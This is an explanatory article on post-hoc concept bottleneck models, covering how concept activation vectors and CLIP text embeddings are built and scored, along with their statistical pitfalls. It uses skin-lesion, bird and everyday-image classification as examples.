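# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models: predicting from concept scores read off frozen image embeddings

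## What is a post-hoc concept bottleneck?

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that predicts from a list of scores, each standing for a concept a person can name, such as "stripes" or "red". "Post-hoc" means that its builders start from an already trained neural network and leave it unchanged. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) introduced the method in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* and abbreviated it PCBM. Variants soon followed. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) use "post-hoc CBM" for the whole family and "PCBM" for the 2022 method.

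### A skin-lesion classifier with eight concepts

One of the original test cases was telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in HAM10000, a collection of close-up photographs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues started with an Inception network, a standard image-recognition design, that another group had already trained on these photographs. The network outputs only a probability, so a dermatologist who disagrees with it can't see what the prediction was based on. The researchers rebuilt it so that the prediction depends on eight numbers, one for each of eight signs that dermatologists look for.

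The signs come from Derm7pt, a separate set of lesion images with expert annotations. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, had already used them to analyse a different skin-lesion network, and give definitions that condense to this:

| Concept | Appearance | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | Grid of pigmented lines, even in colour, thickness and spacing | Benign lesion |
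| Atypical pigment network | The same kind of grid, but uneven and asymmetric | Melanoma |
| Regular streaks | Lines that extend outwards from the lesion in an orderly way | Benign lesion |
| Irregular streaks | Brown-black extensions spread unevenly along the edge | Melanoma |
| Regular dots and globules | Small pigmented spots, central or on the network lines; larger ones uniform | Benign lesion |
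| Irregular dots and globules | Spots in other places; larger ones varied in size, shape and colour | Melanoma |
| Regression structures | Fine grey-blue dots, or patches whiter than the surrounding skin | Melanoma |
| Blue-whitish veil | Structureless blue blotch under a whitish haze | Melanoma |

Even doctors disagree noticeably when they identify these signs, as Lucieri and colleagues point out, so the concepts are harder to identify on skin than a table of them suggests.

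The backbone is the trained image network with its final classification layer removed. It turns an image into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers. No single number has an obvious meaning, but a simple classifier can often do well using all of them together. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on embeddings, and it is the usual baseline for how well the embedding works without a bottleneck.

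One reason to want a bottleneck is that a classifier can rely on a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and a class that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. For example, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured calibration patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign skin images (46%) from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public archive, but in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A standard classifier that they trained on the archive partly relied on the patches, and it misdiagnosed significantly more malignant lesions when they pasted patches into the images. Measuring its accuracy on the archive alone would not have revealed this reliance.

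### The original concept bottleneck and its costs

The idea of predicting through concepts is older than the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern neural networks, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 resulting works by 2025. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two stages. A network maps the image to concept predictions, and a second, usually much simpler model predicts the class from those concept predictions alone.

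Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. The concept predictor and the final-task predictor can be trained independently, in sequence, or jointly. In joint training, a coefficient sets how much concept errors count relative to errors on the final task.

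Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. For knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the model grades the severity of arthritis from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For CUB, a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs, it picks one of 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The design is attractive because a user can correct the concept values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the grade. When they simulated these corrections using the true labels, fixing two of the ten signs cut the grade's typical error (root mean square error, with grades from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

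Yuksekgonul and colleagues aimed to remove three limitations of this design. First, a CBM needs concept labels on its training images, which on CUB means 112 labels per photograph, and real datasets rarely have them. Second, it is often less accurate than an unrestricted network, and if the concepts do not suffice for the task, there is no clear way to close the gap. Third, a correction applies to only one image, so after someone corrects the bone-spur value for one patient, the model is just as likely to make the same mistake on the next.

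Judging by Koh and colleagues' figures, the complaint about accuracy is the weakest of these. On knee X-rays, the joint bottleneck had a slightly lower error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On birds, it misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the standard network, though the versions with separately trained stages did worse, at about 24%. The cost of labels is harder to dispute, and Koh and colleagues named it as a drawback themselves.

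PCBM takes its concept labels from a separate, much smaller set of images, or replaces them with text descriptions. When the concepts aren't enough for a task, a hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a second predictor that reads the embedding directly. Users can also change the weights that link concepts to classes, and each edit applies to the predictions for every image.

### The objection to reading concepts out of finished models

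Koh and colleagues had considered the cheaper route of looking for concepts inside a finished network, and had argued against it on two grounds.

The first was accuracy. They trained linear probes to predict concepts from the activations of their standard networks, and compared the results with the concept predictions of their bottleneck models.

| Concept prediction | Linear probe on standard network | Bottleneck model |
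|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays: root mean square error | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays: correlation with true value | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Birds: error rate | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Birds: F1 score | 0.77 | 0.92 |

For the X-rays, they probed the network at several depths and reported the best result, so an unlucky choice of layer does not explain the gap. For the birds, the F1 score is more informative than the error rate, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a probe that always predicted "absent" would have a low error rate. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases the probe finds.

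The bird figures also need a caveat, because Koh and colleagues used majority votes to smooth out noisy annotations. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same concept labels, whether or not the feature is visible. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels agree with the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore have an error of about 0.18. A model can reach 0.03 only by recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes, so some of the bottleneck's lead on birds may come from recognising species. The knee labels describe individual X-rays, so this problem does not affect the knee comparison.

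The second, more fundamental ground was that even if a probe finds a direction in the network's activations that predicts joint-space narrowing well, it is unclear how to change the activations so as to alter only that concept. The later layers take in all the activations. Without a way to intervene, it is hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction at all. Lucieri and colleagues' skin study had a similar limit. They found directions for the dermatological signs in a finished network and measured how often a small step along each would raise the output for a given diagnosis, but the classifier itself stayed the same and gave doctors no way to adjust a concept such as "streaks".

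PCBM meets this second point by construction. It replaces the old classification layer with a new one whose only inputs are the concept scores, so the effect of changing a score can be calculated exactly. Suppose the weight from blue-whitish veil to "malignant" is 1.5 (an invented figure). Lowering the veil score by 0.4 then lowers the model's raw output for "malignant" by 0.6, regardless of what else is in the image. However, the PCBM is a new model. Its weights describe how it reaches a prediction, and the original network may have used the same embedding quite differently. The new layer also doesn't address the first point, so if a direction in the backbone tracks its concept poorly, the PCBM inherits the error.

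Users can also intervene without replacing the classifier. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) train a probe on a small set of images with concept labels. When a user corrects some concept values, an optimiser searches for activations close to the original ones that make the probe's output match the correction. The remaining layers of the original network then compute a new prediction. In their example, correcting concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changes a mistaken prediction of "otter" to "grizzly bear". Koh and colleagues' objection therefore described the tools of 2020 fairly, but it applies less well to later ones.

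### From image to prediction

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, who replicated the method, boil the conversion down to dropping the old classifier, adding a layer that projects onto concepts, and training a new classifier. In the notation of Yuksekgonul and colleagues it goes like this:

1. Freeze the backbone $f$, which maps an image $x$ to an embedding $f(x)$ of $d$ numbers.
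2. Build the concept bank $C$. Each of the $N_c$ concepts gets a concept vector $c_i$, a direction in the embedding space. It comes either from images with and without the concept, in which case it is a concept activation vector (CAV), or from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places matching images and captions close together. The vectors form the rows of $C$, a matrix with $N_c$ rows and $d$ columns.
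3. Score the image. Projecting $f(x)$ onto the concept vectors gives $f_C(x)$, a list of $N_c$ concept scores. Each says how strongly the embedding points along one concept vector.
4. Fit the class predictor $g$, which maps the scores to one of $K$ classes.

For the skin model, $N_c$ is 8 and $K$ is 2. Each concept vector used 50 images that show the sign and 50 that do not, so the whole concept bank used 800 concept labels. None of the labeled images had to come from HAM10000.

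The backbone never changes. The concept vectors stay fixed too while the class predictor trains, so at this stage the class labels cannot bend a concept vector towards whatever helps the diagnosis. In Koh and colleagues' joint version they can. Only the weights and offsets of $g$ remain to be fitted to the task. (The skin backbone had met the diagnoses earlier, of course, when its makers trained it on HAM10000.)

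### How the class predictor is fitted

The class predictor could be a decision tree or another readable model, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a linear one, $g(f_C(x)) = w^\top f_C(x) + b$. For classification, a softmax function turns its outputs into probabilities. Training solves

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(f_C(x)),\,y)\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N_c K}\,\Omega(g), \qquad \Omega(g) = \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 .$$

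The first term is the average loss over the training data $\mathcal{D}$ of images $x$ with class labels $y$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is typically cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $N_c K$, the number of concept–class pairs, stops the penalty from growing just because the concept bank is bigger.

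$\Omega$ is the elastic-net penalty, which mixes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$ (the L1 part), with the sum of their squares, $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. The mixing parameter $\alpha$ was 0.99 in all the experiments, so the penalty is almost entirely L1.

The L1 penalty makes the predictor sparse. A squared penalty pulls a weight towards zero with a force proportional to the weight, so the weight rarely reaches zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard however small the weight is. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, the solution without a penalty is $w=a$. Adding $t\,w^2$ moves the solution to $a/(1+2t)$, which is closer to zero but still nonzero if $a$ is nonzero. Adding $t\,|w|$ moves it $t$ closer to zero, or to exactly zero if $|a| \le t$. In the full model, a concept keeps a nonzero weight only if moving its weight away from zero reduces the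 loss faster than it increases the penalty, so a strong enough penalty sets most concept weights to zero.

A model that uses eight skin concepts has only eight weights, which anyone can read. But for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a bank of 170 concepts, which requires 17,000 weights, one for each pair of concept and class.

### Reading the weights

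The explanation for a class is a list of the concepts with the largest positive weights for it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues show the top three. For "malignant" they are blue-whitish veil, atypical pigment network and irregular streaks; for "benign" they are typical pigment network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules. Dermatologists would expect all six associations. In the CIFAR models, the concepts listed for "rose" are flower, thorns and red.

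The lists can also reveal unwanted associations. In a model for everyday scenes, the top five concepts for "hair drier" were shower, bathroom, toiletry, plumbing fixture and toilet, which mostly describe the room rather than the object. The top five for "cup" included table and dining table, but also "coaster brake", a bicycle part, presumably because a coaster is also a mat for cups.

Such a list can only contain concepts from the bank. The eight skin concepts don't include coloured calibration patches, so if patches in the training images influenced the scores, the effect would appear under the name of some dermatological sign, and the list would still look plausible.

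Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect, because estimating that effect means accounting for interactions between concepts. A weight gives the change in the output when one score changes and the others are held fixed, but in real lesions the signs tend to occur together. When two concepts carry much the same information, the L1 penalty can also put all the weight on one and leave the other at zero, so a zero weight does not show that a concept is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

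Even a correct explanation of how the model predicts a disease may not explain what causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis. A model can use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting the swelling value can improve the prediction, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause osteoarthritis.

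## How are concept vectors learned from labeled images?

Concept vectors learned from labeled images are called concept activation vectors (CAVs), and they predate PCBM. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to examine trained networks, for example to measure how strongly a "zebra" prediction depends on stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adopted the same fitting procedure for PCBM.

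### Fitting a single vector

For the concept "stripes", the steps are:

1. Collect positive images, which show stripes, and negative images, which do not. Kim and colleagues defined some of their concepts with only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both groups through the frozen backbone and keep the embeddings. It must be the same backbone that the finished model will use, because a direction in one network's embedding space has no meaning in another's.
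3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of embeddings apart. PCBM uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between the groups.
4. Take the normal of that boundary, the vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the side with the stripes.

The SVM solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(w^\top f(x_i) + b)\big),$$

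where $t_i$ is $+1$ for a positive image and $-1$ for a negative one, and the fitted $w$ is the CAV. The first term favours a wide margin. The second charges a penalty for every image that lands inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and the constant $C$ sets how heavily those violations count.

The constant matters because there are so few images. With 100 images and an embedding of several hundred numbers or more, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, however the images are grouped. Perfect accuracy on the images used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the backbone represents the concept. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. To guard against this, they refit each CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of random negatives, and accepted a concept only if its measured effect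 on the class differed significantly from no effect across the runs. For a concept bank, a simpler check is the classifier's accuracy on images it was not fitted on.

In the example commands of their published code, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit every concept bank with five values of $C$ (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10). The command for training a bird model loads the bank fitted with $C = 0.1$. The instructions include no rule for choosing among the five values, though accuracy on held-out images would be the natural criterion.

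### Choosing the negatives

Random photographs are the usual negatives, because they need no labeling. Kim and colleagues also use images of related concepts. If the negatives for "striped" are dotted and meshed textures, the vector stands for "striped rather than dotted or meshed", which helps an analyst tell similar concepts apart. Yuksekgonul and colleagues draw their negatives from annotated datasets and require only that the concept is missing.

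The choice of negative images makes a large difference on skin lesions. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, to detect melanoma. They then fitted CAVs for 12 clinical signs from Derm7pt, the expert-annotated collection that PCBM's skin concepts come from, using 70 images per concept and 30 random draws of negatives. The concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, at worst no better than guessing, when the negatives were random lesion images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images that the experts had marked as lacking the structure altogether.

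The second set of vectors had a different defect, which was that concepts with opposite meanings were often each other's nearest neighbours. "Regular vascular structures", for example, had a zero or negative similarity to every concept except "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this, because the pattern disappeared when they used random ones. Images without visible vessels differ from images of both regular and irregular vessels in the same way, so part of each vector probably represents only the presence of vessels. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful explanations.

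Their network differs from the skin PCBM's Inception backbone, so these accuracies do not carry over to the PCBM's eight concept vectors. But the PCBM's concept bank contains similar pairs, such as regular and irregular streaks. For such a pair, the most useful negative examples for "regular" may well be the irregular ones.

### The banks behind PCBM

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built three banks from labeled images:

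| Source | Concepts | Examples | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRODEN, a collection labeled for objects, scenes, textures and other visual properties | 170 | Dog, snow, stripes, blurriness | Everyday objects and scenes |
| CUB, the bird photographs | 112 | Wing shape, back pattern, eye colour | Bird species |
| Derm7pt, skin lesions | 8 | Blue-whitish veil, regression structures | Benign or malignant lesion |

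The paper specifies 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, although the example command in the code sets 100 of each for the bird concepts. At 50 of each, the bird concept bank needs 11,200 labels. In the original concept bottleneck model, that many labels would cover 100 training photographs.

Only the bird concepts came from the task's own training images. The everyday concepts and the skin signs came from separate datasets, so nobody had to label CIFAR images for concepts such as stripes. A hospital with thousands of images labeled only by diagnosis could likewise learn its concept vectors from a small public dataset. However, a vector learned on one kind of image may not measure the same concept on another.

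A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the positive images from the negative ones, so borrowed images can also teach it associations beyond the named concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that CAVs can inherit the biases of the concept dataset. Kim and colleagues had earlier learned a CAV for "CEO" from photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

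### Four estimators, two directions

Methods other than an SVM can also get a direction from two groups of embeddings. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean embeddings of the $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative images, and let $\mu$ be the mean embedding of all $n$ images. Let $\bar t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the labels $t_i$.

| Estimator | Concept vector |
|---|---|
| SVM normal | The $w$ that solves the SVM problem above |
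| Normalised difference of means | $(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\,/\,\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_-\rVert_2$ |
| PatternCAV | $\frac{1}{n\,\sigma_t^2}\sum_i (f(x_i) - \mu)(t_i - \bar t)$ |
| FastCAV | $(\mu_+ - \mu)\,/\,\lVert \mu_+ - \mu\rVert_2$ |

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed PatternCAV, which predicts the embedding from the concept label, the reverse of what an SVM does. The fitted vector describes how the embedding changes when the concept appears. To make the computation faster, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, point the vector from the mean embedding of all the images to the mean embedding of the positive images.

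Three of the four rows give the same direction. With labels 0 and 1, the PatternCAV formula reduces to $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. For FastCAV, substituting $\mu = (n_+\mu_+ + n_-\mu_-)/n$ gives

$$\mu_+ - \mu = \frac{n_-}{n}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

so it differs from the difference of means only in length. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, pointed out this equivalence, and showed that ridge regression, another linear classifier, approaches the same direction when its penalty is strong and the groups are of equal size. The SVM does something similar. If the groups are equal and $C$ is so small that every image lies inside the margin, the solution is $w = C\sum_i t_i f(x_i)$, again a multiple of the difference of means. The choice of $C$ therefore partly decides which direction the SVM returns.

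Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs, using 60 concept images and 60 random images per fit, and found FastCAV 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. This speedup is useful for studying many layers of a large network, where a single layer can output more than a million numbers. It matters much less for a PCBM, which needs perhaps 170 vectors in one comparatively short embedding.

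### Why the best separator can miss the concept's direction

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. Adding stripes to an image raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept's direction is $(1, 0)$. The images also differ in brightness, which moves both numbers together along the diagonal with a variance of 1. Each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.5.

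The difference of means recovers $(1, 0)$, apart from sampling error, because brightness averages out over the two groups. But the first number alone is a mediocre detector, since a high value may come from stripes or from brightness. The second number contains no information about stripes but some about brightness, so subtracting half of it from the first cancels part of the brightness. This gives the direction that separates the groups best, $(1, -0.5)$, which is 27 degrees from the concept's direction. The gap between the group means is still 1, while the variance within each group falls from 1 to 0.75. If the noise is Gaussian, accuracy rises from 69% to 72%.

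Pahde and colleagues derive the general formula for this set-up. If the distractor points along $(\sin\varphi, \cos\varphi)$ with variance 1, and the independent noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the weight vector with the least variance is proportional to

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\varphi}\right).$$

The example above has $\varphi = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. The correction helps more when the independent noise is reduced to 0.1. The tilt then grows to 40 degrees, and accuracy rises from 74% along the concept's direction to 88% along the tilted one. The two directions coincide when the distractor is absent, or when it is parallel or perpendicular to the concept. This fits the conditions under which Schmalwasser and colleagues say FastCAV matches Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical separator, which are that both groups are Gaussian and spread equally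 in all directions. They call these assumptions strong.

Pahde and colleagues tested whether real networks show the same divergence. To find the true direction, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin lesion with and without an inserted timestamp, and took the difference between the two embeddings. On three datasets and across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, PatternCAV was closer to this difference than the SVM normal was, but the SVM normal separated the groups better.

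The distinction matters most when someone uses the vector to change a network. Pahde and colleagues trained skin classifiers to rely on the timestamp, then retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. On test images that all carried a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with the SVM normal and to 0.69 with PatternCAV. PatternCAV's advantage was much smaller with a ResNet50, whose accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.68 with the SVM normal and to 0.71 with PatternCAV.

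A PCBM uses its concept vectors to measure how strongly a concept is present, not to move embeddings along them. In the two-number example, the tilted direction measures this better because brightness affects its score only half as much. Pahde and colleagues themselves say that SVM-type vectors may be the better choice for post-hoc concept bottlenecks, since the class predictor can compensate for a tilted direction. Their argument supports PCBM's original choice, but it is not a measured result. The tilted direction also corrects for brightness only if brightness behaves the same way in the task images as in the concept images.

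### How much the negatives' luck of the draw matters

Different random sets of negatives give somewhat different vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured this variation in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. For numbers of negatives $N$ from 10 to 300, they drew 50 sets of negatives, fitted a CAV with each, and added up the variances of the vector's entries, repeating the whole experiment ten times. The total variance fell roughly as $1/N$ for every estimator they tried and for networks that process images, text, tables, or images and text together. They also proved that this rate holds in the limit of many negatives, under mild conditions, when the positive images stay fixed. Going from 50 to 200 negatives should therefore cut the variance due to the choice of negatives to a quarter.

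Extra negatives do nothing about the luck of the draw among the positives, however. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the vector as

$$\frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-},$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe the spread of the two groups. If the groups are equally spread, 50 images of each give $\Sigma/25$, and an unlimited supply of negatives would bring that down only to $\Sigma/50$. A PCBM builder can halve the variance for free in this way, but after that needs more labeled positives.

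Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for getting a stable vector, because it gave the least variable CAVs for a given amount of computing time. Averaging over repeated runs is better for the summary score that Kim and colleagues compute from CAVs. That score counts the images for which a step along the CAV raises the class output, so images near the dividing line keep switching between counted and not counted even when the vector hardly changes. PCBM's concept scores do not have this problem, because they vary smoothly with the vector.

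A CAV can be stable and still be misleading. Drawing more negative examples from the same pool makes it converge, but a different pool can make it converge to a different vector. Schnoor and colleagues criticise earlier work for largely overlooking how arbitrary the choice of pool is.

### Entangled concepts

Concepts that occur together are hard to tell apart in an embedding. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. Nicolson and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. They trained networks on three versions of it and compared the CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

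| Training images | Similarity between "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Every combination of colour, shape and texture equally likely | No positive association |
| Red shapes are always triangles | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangle only ever occur together | Almost as high as between repeated CAVs for one concept |

Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities. The vector for "red" therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green".

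Entanglement can make an irrelevant concept look important. In the second version, the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues indicated that "red" contributed to the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network almost certainly did not use colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The test gave this result because the "red" vector pointed partly towards "triangle".

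A concept bank built from ordinary photographs will contain many pairs of concepts that tend to appear together, such as snow and mountains or pillows and beds. Their vectors overlap, so one concept's score partly reflects the other. More images of the same kind will not separate them, but adding images that show one concept without the other, such as a pillow on a lawn, helps if the backbone already represents the two differently. Comparing all vectors in the bank by cosine similarity is a quick way to find these pairs.

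### Layer and position

A CAV's meaning also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. Nicolson and colleagues found that a step along the "striped" CAV in one layer of a ResNet-50 did not have the same effect on the network as a step along the "striped" CAV in a later layer, though the two agreed more closely than random vectors would. A gap remained even when they optimised the later vector to match. In a network trained on Elements, CAVs for shape concepts were over 93% accurate in each layer tested, yet "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in another. Agreement between layers, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet photographs, but 23% of concept–class pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less.

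PCBM uses only the final embedding, which avoids contradictions between layers. But some simple concepts may be easier to detect in earlier layers. In the skin experiment, for example, the concept classifiers for dark corners and dark image borders became less accurate in later layers.

When a layer keeps separate numbers for separate parts of the image, a concept vector can depend on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs to images with stripes only on the left, and the largest entries of the resulting vectors belonged to the left side, so the vectors represented "stripes on the left". Many backbones, including the ResNet18 behind the bird model, average over all positions before they output the embedding, which removes the most direct form of this problem. For other backbones, randomly flipping the concept images is a simple precaution, and in the skin experiment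 it raised the accuracy of the concept classifiers for dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

### Concepts that no flat boundary can separate

All four estimators assume that the concept corresponds to a single direction. Suppose "medium-sized" objects lie in the middle of an embedding direction, with small objects on one side and large ones on the other. No flat boundary can separate the medium objects from the rest. If small and large objects are equally common, the medium objects and the rest have the same mean, so the difference of means is only sampling noise. The fitting procedure still returns a vector labeled "medium-sized", which looks like any other row of the bank.

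A concept that is not linearly separable can be represented as a region with a curved boundary instead of a vector. Wenkmann and Garreau tested these Concept Activation Regions and found that computing time grew with the square of the number of negatives, compared with linear growth for vectors. Regions also do not fit into PCBM's concept bank, a matrix in which each concept is one row. The remaining options are to split the concept into separable parts, such as "small" and "large", or to leave it out. Held-out accuracy for each concept shows where this is necessary. Nicolson and colleagues found accuracies of 50–65% for skin signs with random negatives, and accuracy that low would be a good reason to doubt that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

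## How can text embeddings replace labeled images?

PCBM needs 100 labels to learn a concept vector from images. When the backbone is CLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues can avoid this labeling by passing a concept's name, such as "stripes", through CLIP's text encoder and using the output as the concept vector.

### Why a word can serve as a concept vector

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both output embeddings with the same number of entries, scaled to length 1. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the web. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the procedure. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. If $f(x_i)$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $u_i$ that of its caption, the loss for matching images to captions is

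$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)^\top u_i/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(f(x_i)^\top u_j/\tau\big)},$$

and a second term of the same form matches captions to images. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among the $N$ on offer. The loss falls when matching pairs have a high dot product and mismatched pairs a low one. The temperature $\tau$ ended at 1/100 after training, so a caption whose dot product is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times its probability.

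Captions that mention stripes come with pictures of zebras, shirts and flags, which have little in common apart from the stripes. The encoders can lower the loss by giving these images and the texts about them a shared component. Striped images then tend to score higher than others along the direction of the "stripes" text embedding. *AdaCBM* (Chowdhury, Phan et al., 2024) describes a text embedding as the normal of a classification boundary, the role the SVM normal plays for a CAV. CLIP's zero-shot classification works the same way, comparing an image with the embeddings of the class names and picking the most similar, without any labeled examples.

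Text embeddings don't require anyone to choose negative images, but they come without the held-out accuracy that can be used to check a CAV. The text encoder returns a vector for any string, including the name of something that CLIP can't recognise in a picture, and labeled images are needed to detect that failure.

### Collecting the words

Each vector takes almost no effort to produce, so most of the work is choosing the words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class name in ConceptNet, an open database that links everyday terms, and kept every term connected to it by one of five relations. The first three examples below are theirs, and the last two only illustrate the relation.

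| Relation | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| hasA | Features | Cat: whiskers, four legs, sharp claws |
| isA | Broader categories | Dog: animal, canine |
| partOf | Parts | Truck: bumper, roof |
| HasProperty | Qualities | Rose: red |
| MadeOf | Materials | Table: wood |

The researchers collected 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 527 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and 822 for 20 object classes in COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. With labeled images, the CIFAR-100 concept bank would have needed 52,700 labels.

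ConceptNet stores facts about words, and some of its terms are hard to see in a picture or have several meanings. In the COCO-Stuff model, "computer brand" is among the top five concepts for "keyboard", and "trunk" is among those for "car". The bare word "trunk" has only one embedding, whether it means part of a car, a tree or an elephant.

Newer methods often get their concept words from a language model. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses lists that GPT-3 generated from class names, with 892 concepts for CIFAR-100 and 4,751 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Researchers can prompt a language model for visible features only, which they can't do with a ConceptNet query.

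### Concepts that nearly name the class

The isA relation adds terms close to the class name. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' COCO-Stuff model, the top five concepts for "clock" include "clock face" and "timepiece", which do little to explain why the model predicts "clock". For "apple" they include "apple tree", "fruit" and "edible fruit", and for "spoon" they include "eating utensil", "utensil" and "cutlery".

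Such terms also make accuracy harder to interpret. The score for "timepiece" is probably close to CLIP's score for the class name. If the bank contains a near-synonym for every class, the class predictor can roughly reproduce CLIP's zero-shot classifier without using the concepts for parts and properties. The model would then be accurate even if its score for "whiskers" were useless.

Whether a superclass causes this problem depends on the other classes. In CIFAR-10, "canine" fits only the dog class and so acts as a second name for it, while "animal" fits six of the ten classes and can't single out any one of them. A builder can find many of these second names by comparing each concept's text embedding with the embeddings of the class names. Chowdhury and colleagues use a different filter, which limits how many concepts with highly correlated scores (above 0.9) enter the bank. This removes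 rewordings of the same idea, but one synonym of the class name would still get through.

### Prompt wording

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' code gives the text encoder only the concept name. A common alternative is to put the name into several templates and average the embeddings. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) uses seven templates, such as "a bad photo of the ..." and "art of the ...". For settings such as "in a tree", it also averages over the names of all ImageNet classes so that no single object dominates the vector. Using the word "object" in place of the class names gave similar results.

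The wording of the text can strongly affect an individual image's scores. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), CLIP chooses "dog" or "frog" for one ImageNet photograph depending on the caption template, even though the templates mean the same thing. This sensitivity is easy to miss in a PCBM because the class predictor trains on the scores from the chosen wording and can compensate for some of the difference.

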